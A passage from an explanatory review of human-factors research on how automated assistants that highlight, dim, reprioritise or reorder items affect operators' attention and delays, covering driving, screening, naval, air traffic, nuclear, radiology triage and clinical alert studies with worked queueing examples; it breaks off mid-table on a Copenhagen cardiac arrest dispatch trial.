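In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard. In the part with warnings, beeps sounded in 80% of the videos, at times ranging from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after. Drivers responded faster with beeps at any of these times than without warnings, and earlier beeps helped most. When the beeps came half a second early, drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard began together. But the earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3 percentage points, perhaps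 because drivers answered before they were sure.

The other 20% of the hazards in that part had no warning, and drivers located them about as quickly as hazards in a separate part without warnings. Relying on the beeps therefore did not measurably delay drivers when the system failed to sound. By contrast, Wolfe and colleagues found that accuracy fell when a ring surrounded the wrong object.

In the second experiment, 48 other drivers had to decide whether each video contained a hazard, and half of the videos did not. The beeps were right in 80% of the videos for one group and 50% for the other. The beeps did not significantly change how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards, and a further statistical test favoured the conclusion that they had no effect. Song and Wolfe think frequent false alarms led drivers to ignore the warnings. Each driver heard at least 20 false alarms,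 compared with 8 or fewer in several earlier studies. Drivers also answered correctly about 93% of the time, so there was little room for a warning to help.

The ring influenced drivers more than the beeps did, even though half of the rings surrounded the wrong object. One reason may be that the ring drew attention to a particular place, while the beeps left drivers free to look anywhere. Another may be that every video with a ring contained a hazard, so the ring always appeared when a response was needed. The beeps in the second experiment sometimes sounded when there was no hazard. These differences occurred together, so the studies do not show how much each contributed. A warning that people have learned to ignore seems unlikely to distract them from other items, but it would also be of little use.

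Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested an aid that indicated whether a bag contained a weapon but did not show where it was. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They saw each whole image for only a fifth of a second, then had to inspect it through a small window that they moved with the mouse. Some had 5 seconds for each bag and others had 10. The aid was available in half of the trials and was right 85% of the time.

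The participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). Those with less time missed more weapons, but they did not depend on the aid more than those with 10 seconds did. Earlier studies had found that people depended on an aid more under time pressure, although Rieger and colleagues note that those studies imposed much stricter time limits. Their own participants also had little reason to depend on an aid that was less accurate than they were.

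When a bag contained no weapon, people with the aid stopped searching sooner and uncovered less of the picture. If they did the same when the aid wrongly cleared a bag, they would be more likely to miss the weapon. The experiment provides little evidence about this, because the aid missed only one weapon in each block of 60 bags and each person completed only two blocks with it.

Rieger and colleagues also put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the picture, without highlighting it. Participants found weapons there about 0.4 seconds faster than elsewhere. With 5 seconds per bag, they were also 4.8 percentage points more accurate there, but with 10 seconds accuracy did not differ. Time pressure therefore made people worse at finding weapons in unusual places, even though it did not make them depend more on the aid. An assistant that usually highlights the same part of a display might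 similarly lead operators to look there first and miss more items elsewhere when time is short.

### Unmarked cancers in medical images

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a medical image that may show disease. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when the software fails to mark a cancer. Twenty trained readers examined breast X-rays from 60 cases with the software's marks available. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers for which the software's output was wrong. A separate group of 19 readers examined the same cases without the software.

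The readers with the software detected fewer cancers overall, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software failed to mark correctly. Both groups examined the same images, so the difference can't be due to these cancers being harder to see. But the groups consisted of different people, so some of the difference may reflect their skill. The overall loss is also a poor guide to ordinary screening, where the software would fail on a much smaller share of cancers.

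Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) used eye tracking to investigate the cause in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* Volunteers without medical training looked for faint targets in visual noise, which imitated the difficulty of reading a medical image. For some volunteers, a simulated detection system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

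In the first experiment, the marks mainly helped people work out where a target might be. They improved people's overall ability to tell targets from distractors, but people missed more unmarked targets than they did without marks. In the second experiment, the marks instead helped people decide whether something they had found was a target. They brought no measurable benefit, but they also didn't significantly increase misses of unmarked targets. The toy-block experiment showed a similar trade-off, in which the arrow helped more than the icon when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong.

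In both of Drew and colleagues' experiments, people with the marks examined less of the image. This would explain why they missed more targets in the first experiment, but they did not miss significantly more in the second. A narrower search may therefore matter more when people need to search widely to find the target.

Newer detection software may leave fewer cancers unmarked. But readers may search less of the image as the marks become more reliable, so the software's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how many of the remaining cancers they will find. To measure this effect, a study would have to take the cancers the software leaves unmarked and compare how often readers find them with and without the software.

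## What happens to items the assistant dims or gives a lower alarm priority?

An assistant can also draw attention to important items by dimming everything else. This avoids adding colour and movement to a crowded screen, but it makes some mistakes more harmful. If the assistant dims an important item by mistake, the operator has to notice something fainter than it would have been with no assistant, whereas an item the assistant fails to highlight looks the same as before.

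The earlier example of an operator watching ten equally prominent areas shows how this could affect delay. Suppose the assistant dims seven of the areas, halving the weight of each from 1 to 0.5. The ten weights now add up to 6.5.

| Where the event happens | Chance per look | Average time to look at the event | Missed after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any area, with no dimming | 1/10 | 20 seconds | 21% |
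| One of the three undimmed areas | 1/6.5 | 13 seconds | 8% |
| One of the seven dimmed areas | 1/13 | 26 seconds | 30% |

The delay in the dimmed areas is limited because those areas compete mostly with each other. If the assistant chose the seven dimmed areas at random, 70% of events would happen in them, and the average time would rise to about 22 seconds. Dimming shortens the average only if fewer than about 54% of events happen in the dimmed areas. These weights are invented, and the real effect would depend on how strongly the assistant dims an area and how well the operator already knows where to look.

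### The naval dimming experiment

St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, tested dimming with 27 experienced US Navy users. In a realistic air defence simulation, the users monitored a crowded airspace and took defensive action against aircraft that posed a significant threat. An algorithm continuously assessed every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones, but kept them on the display.

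With dimming, users responded to threatening aircraft 25% sooner than with an ordinary display. The benefit was greatest for threats in more peripheral locations, where the SEEV model would predict the longest delays without dimming. Twenty-five of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display.

The users spot-checked the algorithm's assessments rather than simply accepting them, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) report in an earlier conference paper on the experiment that dimming increased the attention users gave to threats. Users therefore seem to have gained time by looking more at the threatening aircraft while still checking some of the others.

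Users made similar judgements with and without dimming, which is reassuring, but they could have reached the right judgement about a wrongly dimmed aircraft too late. The 25% improvement is an average for threatening aircraft, so it could hide such delays, as an average can with highlighting. Suppose users took 20 seconds to respond to a threat on the ordinary display and an average of 15 seconds with dimming. If the algorithm wrongly dimmed one threat in 20, users could still average 15 seconds by taking 14 seconds for each of the other 19 and 34 seconds for the dimmed one. The experiment does not establish how harmful the algorithm's errors are.

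A dimmed aircraft can also become dangerous later, for example by turning towards the ship. Because the algorithm kept reassessing every aircraft, it could return this one to full brightness, but only if it recognised the new threat. Otherwise the user would have to find the change during a spot check. (The same research group also developed tools that list recent changes for users to review.)

St. John and colleagues considered the users' distrust appropriate, and that distrust probably limited the harm from errors. Users might check less often if they had worked with the algorithm for months or if it were more accurate, as the results with helmet-mounted displays suggest.

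The designer also has to decide how many aircraft to dim. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an associated experiment that compared two dimmed displays with an ordinary one, and a medium cutoff for the algorithm with a high one. If an aircraft must score above the cutoff to stay bright, a higher cutoff reduces clutter but makes the algorithm more likely to dim a real threat.

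Other ways of making symbols less prominent can help too. In *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays*, 15 air force pilots searched displays on which the less relevant symbols were dimmed, dotted, shrunk or removed. They were faster and more accurate with each method than with a cluttered display. This suggests that an assistant can speed up a search without removing anything, although it does not show that the four methods are equally good.

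### Five ways to notify an air traffic controller

The naval users responded sooner when the assistant made other aircraft less prominent. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) measured how long people take to notice alerts that are themselves more or less prominent. The participants were 30 specialists from the French civil aviation research centre, mostly engineers, with five controllers among them.

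The participants guided an aircraft along a route on a large screen by entering instructions such as a new altitude. Occasionally, a notification appeared on another aircraft at least 18.75 centimetres away, and they had about 20 seconds to click on that aircraft before the notification counted as missed. Each person saw eight notifications of each design, for a total of 240 per design.

| Design | What happened on the screen | Missed | Response time | Accuracy on the main task |
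|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Orange-red text appeared beside the aircraft | 20 (8.3%) | Slow | Higher |
| Colour-Blink | The coloured text blinked | 21 (8.8%) | Slow | Higher |
| Box-Animation | Four yellow chevrons pulsed around the text | 0 | Fast | Higher |
| Halo | Circles closed in on the aircraft, starting from the one the person was guiding | 0 | Fastest | Lower |
| Shadow-Mask | Everything else on the screen darkened and the aircraft vibrated | 0 | Fastest | Lower |

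People took more than twice as long to respond to the two colour designs as to the other three, a difference of about 3 seconds. Average response times must therefore have been under 3 seconds for the three more animated designs and under 6 seconds for the colour designs. People responded slightly but reliably faster to Halo and Shadow-Mask than to Box-Animation.

Much of the delay seems to have come from finding the alert. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes took longer to reach the colour alerts but rested on every design for about the same time. After looking at an alert, people were also slower to click on the blinking text than on the three more animated designs. They probably didn't deliberately ignore many alerts, because Imbert and colleagues had told them to respond even while entering an instruction.

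People responded to 95% of alerts within 6.4 seconds, so they would probably still have missed the others if those had stayed on the screen longer. People responded more slowly to alerts farther from the aircraft they were guiding, but distance does not explain the misses, since they missed 23 alerts less than 30 centimetres from the aircraft and 18 that were farther away.

French controllers had used both colour designs since 1999, with static text for lower-level warnings and blinking text for urgent conflicts between aircraft. In the experiment, people noticed the blinking text no sooner than the static text and missed it just as often. Designers therefore can't assume that giving an alert a higher official priority makes operators more likely to notice it.

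Imbert and colleagues attribute the success of the pulsing chevrons partly to their movement. But the chevrons also took up more space than the blinking text and were yellow, which people see better than red at the edge of their vision. The experiment did not test these features separately.

Shadow-Mask was the only design that dimmed the rest of the display. It caught people's attention every time, but they made more mistakes guiding their own aircraft, which it had also darkened. Accuracy on the main task was between 75% and 90% for all five designs, but it was significantly lower with Shadow-Mask than with either colour design or Box-Animation.

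The darkening may not have caused those mistakes. People also became less accurate with Halo, which left the rest of the screen at normal brightness, so the interruption alone may have been enough. Participants said that Shadow-Mask forced them to abandon a task that might matter more than the alert, and that the task was hard to resume afterwards. They also thought two alerts at once would be difficult to manage. Imbert and colleagues preferred Box-Animation for ordinary use and would reserve Shadow-Mask for extreme emergencies, such as an imminent crash.

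The naval algorithm continually assessed aircraft and dimmed some of them, leaving the threatening ones bright. Shadow-Mask suddenly darkened everything except one aircraft and kept the rest dark for 20 seconds or until the person responded. This difference may be why dimming helped the naval users with their main task but was associated with more mistakes in air traffic control, although the experiments also differed in participants and tasks.

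### How dynamic alarm prioritisation differs from suppression

In a nuclear control room, an alarm appears when a measurement crosses a set limit. One fault can set off a long series of alarms, many of which give the operators no new information. For example, once the water level in a steam generator passes the "very high" limit, the earlier "high" alarm is no longer much use. A low-pressure alarm may be important while a pump is running but expected when the pump is off.

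Dynamic prioritisation uses such rules to change an alarm's priority as the state of the plant changes. With a fixed priority, the low-pressure alarm would rank the same whether or not the pump was running. Suppression and filtering can use the same rules, but they handle the alarms that the software classes as unimportant differently.

| Method | What happens to an unimportant alarm | How an operator could find it |
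|---|---|---|
| Dynamic prioritisation | It appears silently in a low-priority list on a separate screen | Look at that screen |
| Suppression | It does not appear on the normal displays | Open a list of suppressed alarms |
| Filtering | The software eliminates it | The operator cannot find it |

Dynamic prioritisation gives operators more to look through, while suppression makes them do extra work to retrieve an alarm. With either method, the rules may class a useful alarm as unimportant if the designer did not anticipate the fault.

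### Six crews and eight alarm designs

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, 2000) compared dynamic prioritisation with suppression for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in six crews of two in a full control-room simulator in Norway.

The eight alarm designs differed in how they displayed alarms and how they reduced the number of them. Some showed alarms as tiles in fixed positions, some used fewer tiles with lists of messages, and others put alarms into diagrams of the plant. Processing that dealt with nuisance alarms, such as those caused by momentary fluctuations, roughly halved the number of alarms. Processing that also dealt with redundant alarms left about a quarter of the original number.

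Each crew used every design twice, once in a simpler scenario and once in a more complex one, for 16 trials per crew and 96 in total. The comparison of dynamic prioritisation with suppression used only four of the designs, with 24 trials for each method.

All the crews detected the faults and handled them effectively. The alarm design had no significant effect on a measure of overall plant performance, and few effects on how well operators did their tasks, how much they knew about the plant or how hard they felt they were working.

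The significant effects did not consistently favour one method. Early in the scenarios, operators knew more about the state of the plant with suppression than with dynamic prioritisation, but later they knew less, possibly because a short list helps them identify a new fault, while the complete set of alarms helps them follow what has happened since. Operators said, for example, that after a reactor shutdown they use many otherwise unimportant alarms to confirm that events are happening as expected.

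When the software processed only nuisance alarms, workload ratings were slightly higher with dynamic prioritisation (39) than with suppression (37). When it also processed redundant alarms, they were higher with suppression (41) than with dynamic prioritisation (37). O'Hara and colleagues ran many tests and treated results as significant at p < 0.1, so they warned that some of the effects would be due to chance.

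The operators' preferences were clearer. Ten of the 12 preferred suppression to dynamic prioritisation. They found little useful information in the low-priority list and worried that it might distract them or that they might read the wrong list by mistake. But they wanted to be able to retrieve suppressed alarms, partly because they were not sure the rules would always be right.

The operators identified no important alarm that the processing had removed from the main displays. This is some evidence that the rules suited the 16 scenarios, although an operator who seldom read the low-priority list could have missed an important alarm there. Because the operators identified no such alarm, the study also provides little evidence about how quickly crews would find one that the software had wrongly given a low priority.

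The measure of task performance could also miss delays. An expert checked off whether operators had detected particular events and completed particular actions, with some credit for doing things in the right order. A crew that noticed an alarm late but still did everything required could receive full marks. The study therefore doesn't show whether operators took longer to notice alarms that were given lower priority.

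### Did the crews adapt, or was the study too small?

O'Hara and colleagues argue that the differences were small because all the alarm designs were good and the control room had many other sources of information. Crews could follow a fault on diagrams and graphs of the plant even if an alarm was hard to find. They also considered whether flaws in the experimental design, unsuitable scenarios or poor measures had hidden real differences, and rejected all three.

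The operators' comments support this explanation. Many said that when the message list filled up, they stopped using it and relied on the tiles. They were also reluctant to scroll to alarms on another page, especially when they were busy. One operator said that once he had recognised a fault, he stopped using the alarm system and concentrated on the plant diagrams. If crews changed their methods in this way, reducing the number of alarms would have made less difference to their performance.

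The same cause might explain one of the stranger results. Among the designs that combined tiles and lists, task scores averaged 76 with the stronger processing and 68 with the weaker, yet crews did about as well with no processing as with the stronger version. Perhaps the unprocessed lists became so crowded that crews abandoned them early, while crews stayed focused on the moderately crowded lists for longer. But only six crews took part, so the pattern could also be due to chance.

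O'Hara and colleagues did not discuss whether this small sample might explain the lack of significant effects. Suppose a new alarm design raises task scores by an average of 5 points, and the improvement has a standard deviation of 10 points across crews. A simple paired test of six crews, at the study's threshold of p < 0.1, would detect the improvement only about 28% of the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the average improvement would have to be about 12 points.

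The repeated trials made each crew's average more reliable but did not add crews. The study is therefore good evidence that none of the designs caused these crews to fail, but weak evidence that the designs were equally effective. A moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected, whether or not the crews adapted.

Further experiments could help distinguish the two explanations. O'Hara and colleagues suggested testing crews with no alarm system, and crews with an alarm system but no other displays. They also suggested repeating part of the study in a conventional control room, where operators have fewer other sources of information. If alarm design mattered more there, that would support their explanation. If testing more crews in the original room also showed clear differences, sample size would more likely explain why the first study found so few.

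### Grouping alarms by priority

Crews may be able to work around a poor alarm list when there are few alarms, but not when there are many. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) describes an experiment at Louisiana State University that varied the number of alarms and their order on the screen. The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of oil companies, equipment suppliers and universities, paid for the research.

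More than 30 students learned to use a simulated pipeline and then responded to alarms, which the display either listed in the order they occurred or grouped by priority. The researchers measured how long the students took to acknowledge an alarm and begin to correct the problem, and whether they responded correctly.

The students performed almost equally well at the four lowest alarm rates, which ranged from 1 to 10 alarms in 10 minutes. This was surprising because an influential British industry guideline describes 10 alarms in 10 minutes as "very likely to be unacceptable". At 20 alarms in 10 minutes, the students did significantly worse, but they performed about 40% better with alarms grouped by priority than with alarms in chronological order.

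The 40% figure describes overall performance, so it does not separate gains in speed from gains in accuracy or show what happened to the low-priority alarms. Students may have responded to the urgent alarms much sooner and to the others later. That would usually be worthwhile, but not if the system had given a dangerous fault a low priority.

Experienced operators might also benefit less than the students did. The Loviisa operators said they used the order of alarms to work out what started a fault, which a student with little training may not be able to do. They did not want a separate list for each priority because it would make the order harder to follow. In 2010, the consortium was paying for a second study to test whether the result applied to refinery operators and pipeline controllers.

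Process operators often say they prefer alarms listed in chronological order. ABB and Emerson, two equipment suppliers in the consortium, were therefore considering displays that would list alarms this way when alarm rates were low and automatically group them by priority when rates were high. This might give operators the benefits of both, but it would rearrange the list just when they were busiest.

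### When is de-emphasis worth the cost?

The naval experiment found benefits when the airspace was crowded, and the students did better with priority grouping at the highest alarm rate. The nuclear crews also had a lot to deal with, because their faults were complex, but they had more ways to find out what was happening. An assistant that de-emphasises items may therefore help most on a crowded display that operators can't easily bypass.

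Operators' preferences don't reliably predict whether a design will help. Most of the naval users preferred the display that made them faster, and the air traffic specialists' comments largely matched their results. But most of the nuclear operators preferred suppression even though it had no consistent advantage, and process operators often prefer the order that slowed or confused the students at high alarm rates.

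The air traffic experiment gives the clearest estimate of how often operators miss an item that the assistant makes less prominent. Operators in the experiment missed about 8.5% of the alerts shown as coloured text and none of those shown with the pulsing chevrons. Suppose an assistant normally uses the chevrons for important alerts but wrongly shows one important alert in 50 as coloured text. At the same miss rates, operators would miss about one important alert in 600. If the assistant made this mistake with one important alert in ten, they would miss about one in 120.

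Those figures may be too low for real work, because controllers would have less reason to expect an alert than the participants, who received 40 notifications in about 20 minutes.

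## What happens when an assistant reorders cases or makes alerts less intrusive?

A radiologist with a list of scans opens them one at a time. If an assistant moves a scan from second place to ninth, the radiologist reads seven more scans before reaching it. The scan is no harder to read, and the radiologist may know that it is waiting. Its place in the list can therefore delay action without any failure of eyesight or attention, and the delay depends mostly on how much work is ahead of it.

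### A queue with one reader

Suppose scans arrive at random and one radiologist, who takes 10 minutes on average to read each, is busy 80% of the time. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, a scan waits 40 minutes on average before anyone opens it. Now suppose an AI system flags 20% of the scans and the radiologist always reads flagged scans first. Flagged scans then wait 9.5 minutes on average and the others wait 47.6 minutes.

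These figures come from a standard result in queueing theory. Let ρ be the share of time the radiologist is busy (0.8), and ρ₁ the share spent on flagged scans (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). The mean waits are:

Flagged scans: W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)

Other scans: W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

W₀ is the average time a newly arrived scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. It equals λE[S²]/2, where λ is the number of scans arriving per minute (0.08) and E[S²] is the average of the squared reading time (200 in this example), so W₀ is 8 minutes. An unflagged scan waits longer because the radiologist reads all flagged scans before it, including any that arrive while it is waiting.

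The formula assumes that scans arrive independently of each other and that the radiologist finishes the current scan before starting a flagged one. The example also assumes that flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Real departments have night shifts, backlogs and several readers, so the numbers illustrate how the delay arises but don't predict it for any hospital.

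| Time the radiologist is busy | Scans flagged | Wait in order of arrival | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| 80% | 20% | 40 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 47.6 minutes |
| 80% | 50% | 40 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 66.7 minutes |
| 95% | 20% | 190 minutes | 11.7 minutes | 235 minutes |

Under these assumptions, reordering shortens the wait for some patients and lengthens it for others, but the average wait over all scans stays the same. An urgent scan that the AI fails to flag (a false negative) joins the slower group, and at 80% busy it waits 7.6 minutes longer than it would with no AI. The added wait is about a minute in a quiet department and about 45 minutes in a very busy one. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that such software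 saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, which are also where a false negative adds the most delay.

Urgent patients as a group still gain whenever the AI flags a larger share of urgent scans than of all scans. If it flags 20% of all scans and 90% of the urgent ones, the average wait for urgent scans falls from 40 minutes to 13.3. A hospital worried about the missed 10% might set the AI to flag more. If it then flags half of all scans and 98% of the urgent ones, the average urgent wait is almost the same, at 14.4 minutes. Only 2 in 100 urgent scans are now in the slow group instead of 10, but each of those 2 waits 66.7 minutes instead of 47.6.

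### Urgent conditions that no AI looks for

Most of this software looks for a single disease, so an urgent scan can also end up in the slow group because nobody has installed an AI for that condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models this problem. The work was done at the US Food and Drug Administration, which had by then cleared more than 87 such products.

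One of their scenarios has three kinds of brain emergency: a blocked large artery, a subarachnoid bleed and a subdural bleed. For the sake of the example, they ranked them in that order, from most to least urgent. The simulated hospital has one AI for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, but none for subarachnoid bleeds. Scans take 30 minutes to read, and the AIs are as accurate as the average product on the market.

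If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the formula above gives an average wait of 120 minutes for all patients without AI. With both AIs, patients with a blocked artery wait about 38 minutes, those with a subdural bleed about 37, and those with a subarachnoid bleed about 140. Patients with a subdural bleed, the least urgent of the three groups, therefore overtake those with a subarachnoid bleed, the second most urgent. Patients with a subarachnoid bleed would wait even longer if the subdural AI did not flag a few of their scans by mistake.

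Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that a study covering only the diseases an AI targets will miss this kind of delay. They tested their formulas against simulations but not against a real department with several AIs, because hospitals rarely record both every condition on the list and when someone opened each scan.

### The longest waits in a simulated hospital

In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues used records from a Hamburg hospital to simulate about a million chest X-rays. The simulation included the hospital's daily pattern of arrivals and reporting. An AI checked each X-ray for eight findings. The most urgent was pneumothorax, in which air around a lung can make it collapse.

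| Order of reading | Average time to report a pneumothorax | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes |
| AI that misses 18% of pneumothoraces | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| AI that misses 5% but raises more false alarms | 37 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| First AI, with a limit on waiting time | 39 minutes | 979 minutes |
| AI that makes no mistakes | 30 minutes | 320 minutes |

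The AI more than halved the average wait, but the longest wait grew by almost five hours. An error-free AI would have cut the longest wait too, so the extra hours came from mistakes. Reducing the misses from 18% to 5% did not shorten the longest wait, probably because the more sensitive AI flagged many more healthy patients, whose X-rays went ahead of the ones it still missed. But each longest wait comes from a single X-ray out of roughly 38,000 with a pneumothorax, so small differences between these waits mean little.

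Baltruschat and colleagues do not give an average wait for the missed pneumothoraces alone. The wait for normal X-rays is a rough guide, since the AI would have treated a missed pneumothorax with no other flagged finding as normal. The average wait for normal X-rays rose from 80 to 114 minutes with the AI. That average includes normal X-rays that the AI flagged by mistake and moved forward, so the typical missed case probably waited somewhat longer than 114 minutes.

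The limit on waiting time moves any X-ray that has waited too long to the front of the list, regardless of the AI's assessment. In the simulation, this reversed most of the increase in the longest wait and added only 3 minutes to the average wait. It doesn't require anyone to know which X-rays the AI has misjudged.

### AI-ordered lists in real hospitals

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, the largest trial of an AI-ordered list. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital groups. On randomly chosen days, the software flagged suspicious X-rays in the worklist so that staff could report them immediately. Radiologists could see the AI's marks on the images every day, so the trial isolated the effect of priority.

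Priority reduced the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. It made no difference to the median time to a CT scan, which was 53 days in both groups, and no significant difference to the time to a diagnosis of lung cancer (44 days with priority and 46 without). Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports. The 13 hours saved are also a small part of a process that takes six weeks. Earlier reading might matter more for a stroke, where treatment can begin within the hour, provided someone is free to start it.

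Some patients could still have waited longer despite the faster median. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the AI had classed as normal, and the main results do not give their reporting times separately. The radiologist found an abnormality in 22 of those cases, and the median time to diagnosis for these was 50 days, compared with 38 when both the radiologist and the AI found one. The difference could be due to chance, and it combines data from days when X-rays were prioritised and days when they were not, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reordering.

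In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues found a much bigger change in reporting times at a hospital in Singapore. They had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, report the same ones in an order set by an AI. The median time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for X-rays the AI classed as critical, and from 672 to 64 for normal ones.

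Most of the improvement can't have come from the order, since even the normal X-rays were finished ten times sooner. In the second session the software also drafted the reports, which cut the median time spent on each from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The effect of order shows only in the gap between categories. Critical X-rays took about as long to finish as normal ones in the first session, and less than a third as long in the second. There were only 28 critical X-rays, and the AI had put them in that category. In 33 of the 1,054 cases, radiologists added a finding that the AI had not flagged, but Sridharan and colleagues did not record waiting times in a way that shows how long those patients waited.

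There is therefore little evidence on how long urgent cases actually wait when an AI fails to flag them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, lists the handling of such cases as an open question. It also describes Momin and colleagues' analysis of 38 studies, which found that software that reordered the list cut reporting times by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut them by 7.6%. With a notification, the radiologist still has to decide whether to change the order, and many apparently leave it as it is.

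### Pop-ups and sidebar icons with the same message

Clinical alerts involve the same choice between acting on the user's behalf and leaving a message for the user to find. An interruptive alert opens over the patient's record and requires a response, while a passive one sits at the side of the screen. The two are hard to compare because they usually differ in content as well, but Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) kept the content the same in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*.

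Their trial took place in neurology clinics in Tennessee that did not routinely ask patients about suicide. When a statistical model estimated a patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more, the record system randomly selected one of two alerts for the clinician. In 289 appointments, it opened a pop-up and showed an icon in the patient summary panel. In the other 307, it showed only the icon, labelled "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could see the same pop-up by moving the pointer over it.

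| Outcome | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient's risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians were about 11 times as likely to choose an assessment when they got the pop-up. The 18-fold difference that Walsh and colleagues describe is a ratio of odds. Nearly half of those who chose an assessment after a pop-up recorded none, so some may have clicked only to close the window. The second row is the safer comparison, and it still shows a sixfold difference.

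The icon may have had no effect. A year earlier, when the same clinics used neither alert, a text search found assessments in the notes of 8% of similar appointments. One possible reason is that the system randomised appointments rather than clinicians, so the same clinician could see both versions and might have learned to assume that nothing was wrong when no pop-up appeared. The trial did not record whether clinicians saw the icon, so it can't distinguish those who missed it from those who saw it but did not act on it.

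Screening for suicide risk during an appointment is also not time-critical in the way that treating a falling blood pressure is. The trial by Walsh and colleagues is strong evidence that a quiet alert can go unused, but it measured only whether clinicians acted, so it can't show how long a quiet alert delays those who do respond.

### Drug alerts ranked by severity

If every alert interrupts, prescribers learn to dismiss them. Many hospitals therefore rank warnings about drug interactions by severity and let only the serious ones interrupt. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a study by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not.

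That comparison involves only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. A rate of exactly 100% would also result if the software refused to process the order, in which case the figure would reflect that restriction rather than the prescribers' attention.

Labelling an alert as severe does not ensure that prescribers act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital had classed as "very severe" and found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. They often seem to have been right to do so, because pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half of all the alerts. When the top category contains so many false alarms, moving other alerts to a lower category does little to make the top one stand out.

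### What an interruption costs

The queue example gives a way to estimate the cost of interrupting. Suppose that the radiologist breaks off immediately whenever a flagged scan arrives and later resumes where they stopped. With 20% of scans flagged, the flagged ones wait only 1.9 minutes on average instead of 9.5, and the others 49.5 minutes instead of 47.6, counting the time they spend set aside half-read. (Two of the equations in Mastrianni and colleagues give these figures, although the paper labels them as applying to radiologists who finish the scan in hand.)

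This trade-off is so favorable only if the radiologist can resume reading instantly after an interruption. If they needed two minutes to find their place each time, the unflagged scans would wait about 58 minutes. The flagged scans would be read as quickly as before, but the average wait over all scans would rise from 40 minutes to about 47. In a busy department, a short delay after each interruption adds up to a long wait for everyone the AI has not flagged, including the urgent patients it has missed.

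Hospitals give similar reasons for choosing quieter alerts. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* warns that interruptive alerts add to doctors' mental workload and can delay treatment. In *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*, a team in San Francisco says it told anaesthetists about the gas they were using through a coloured message at the edge of the screen, because a pop-up might have appeared during an emergency. The message was about the climate, so it could wait, and missing it would not hurt the patient.

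*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* turns this reasoning into a rule that alerts should interrupt in proportion to how critical they are, while taking into account what else the clinician is doing. The rule is sensible when the system correctly assesses how critical the problem is. If it underestimates a dangerous problem, the clinician sees only an icon, and the suicide-screening trial suggests that most clinicians will not act on it.

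### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A prominent and accurate alert can also fail. When someone's heart stops, the person who phones for help can start chest compressions, but usually only if the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and tells them what to do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second.

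When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen without blocking their work. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. In the other group, the system recorded the time of the alert but didn't show it.

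The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
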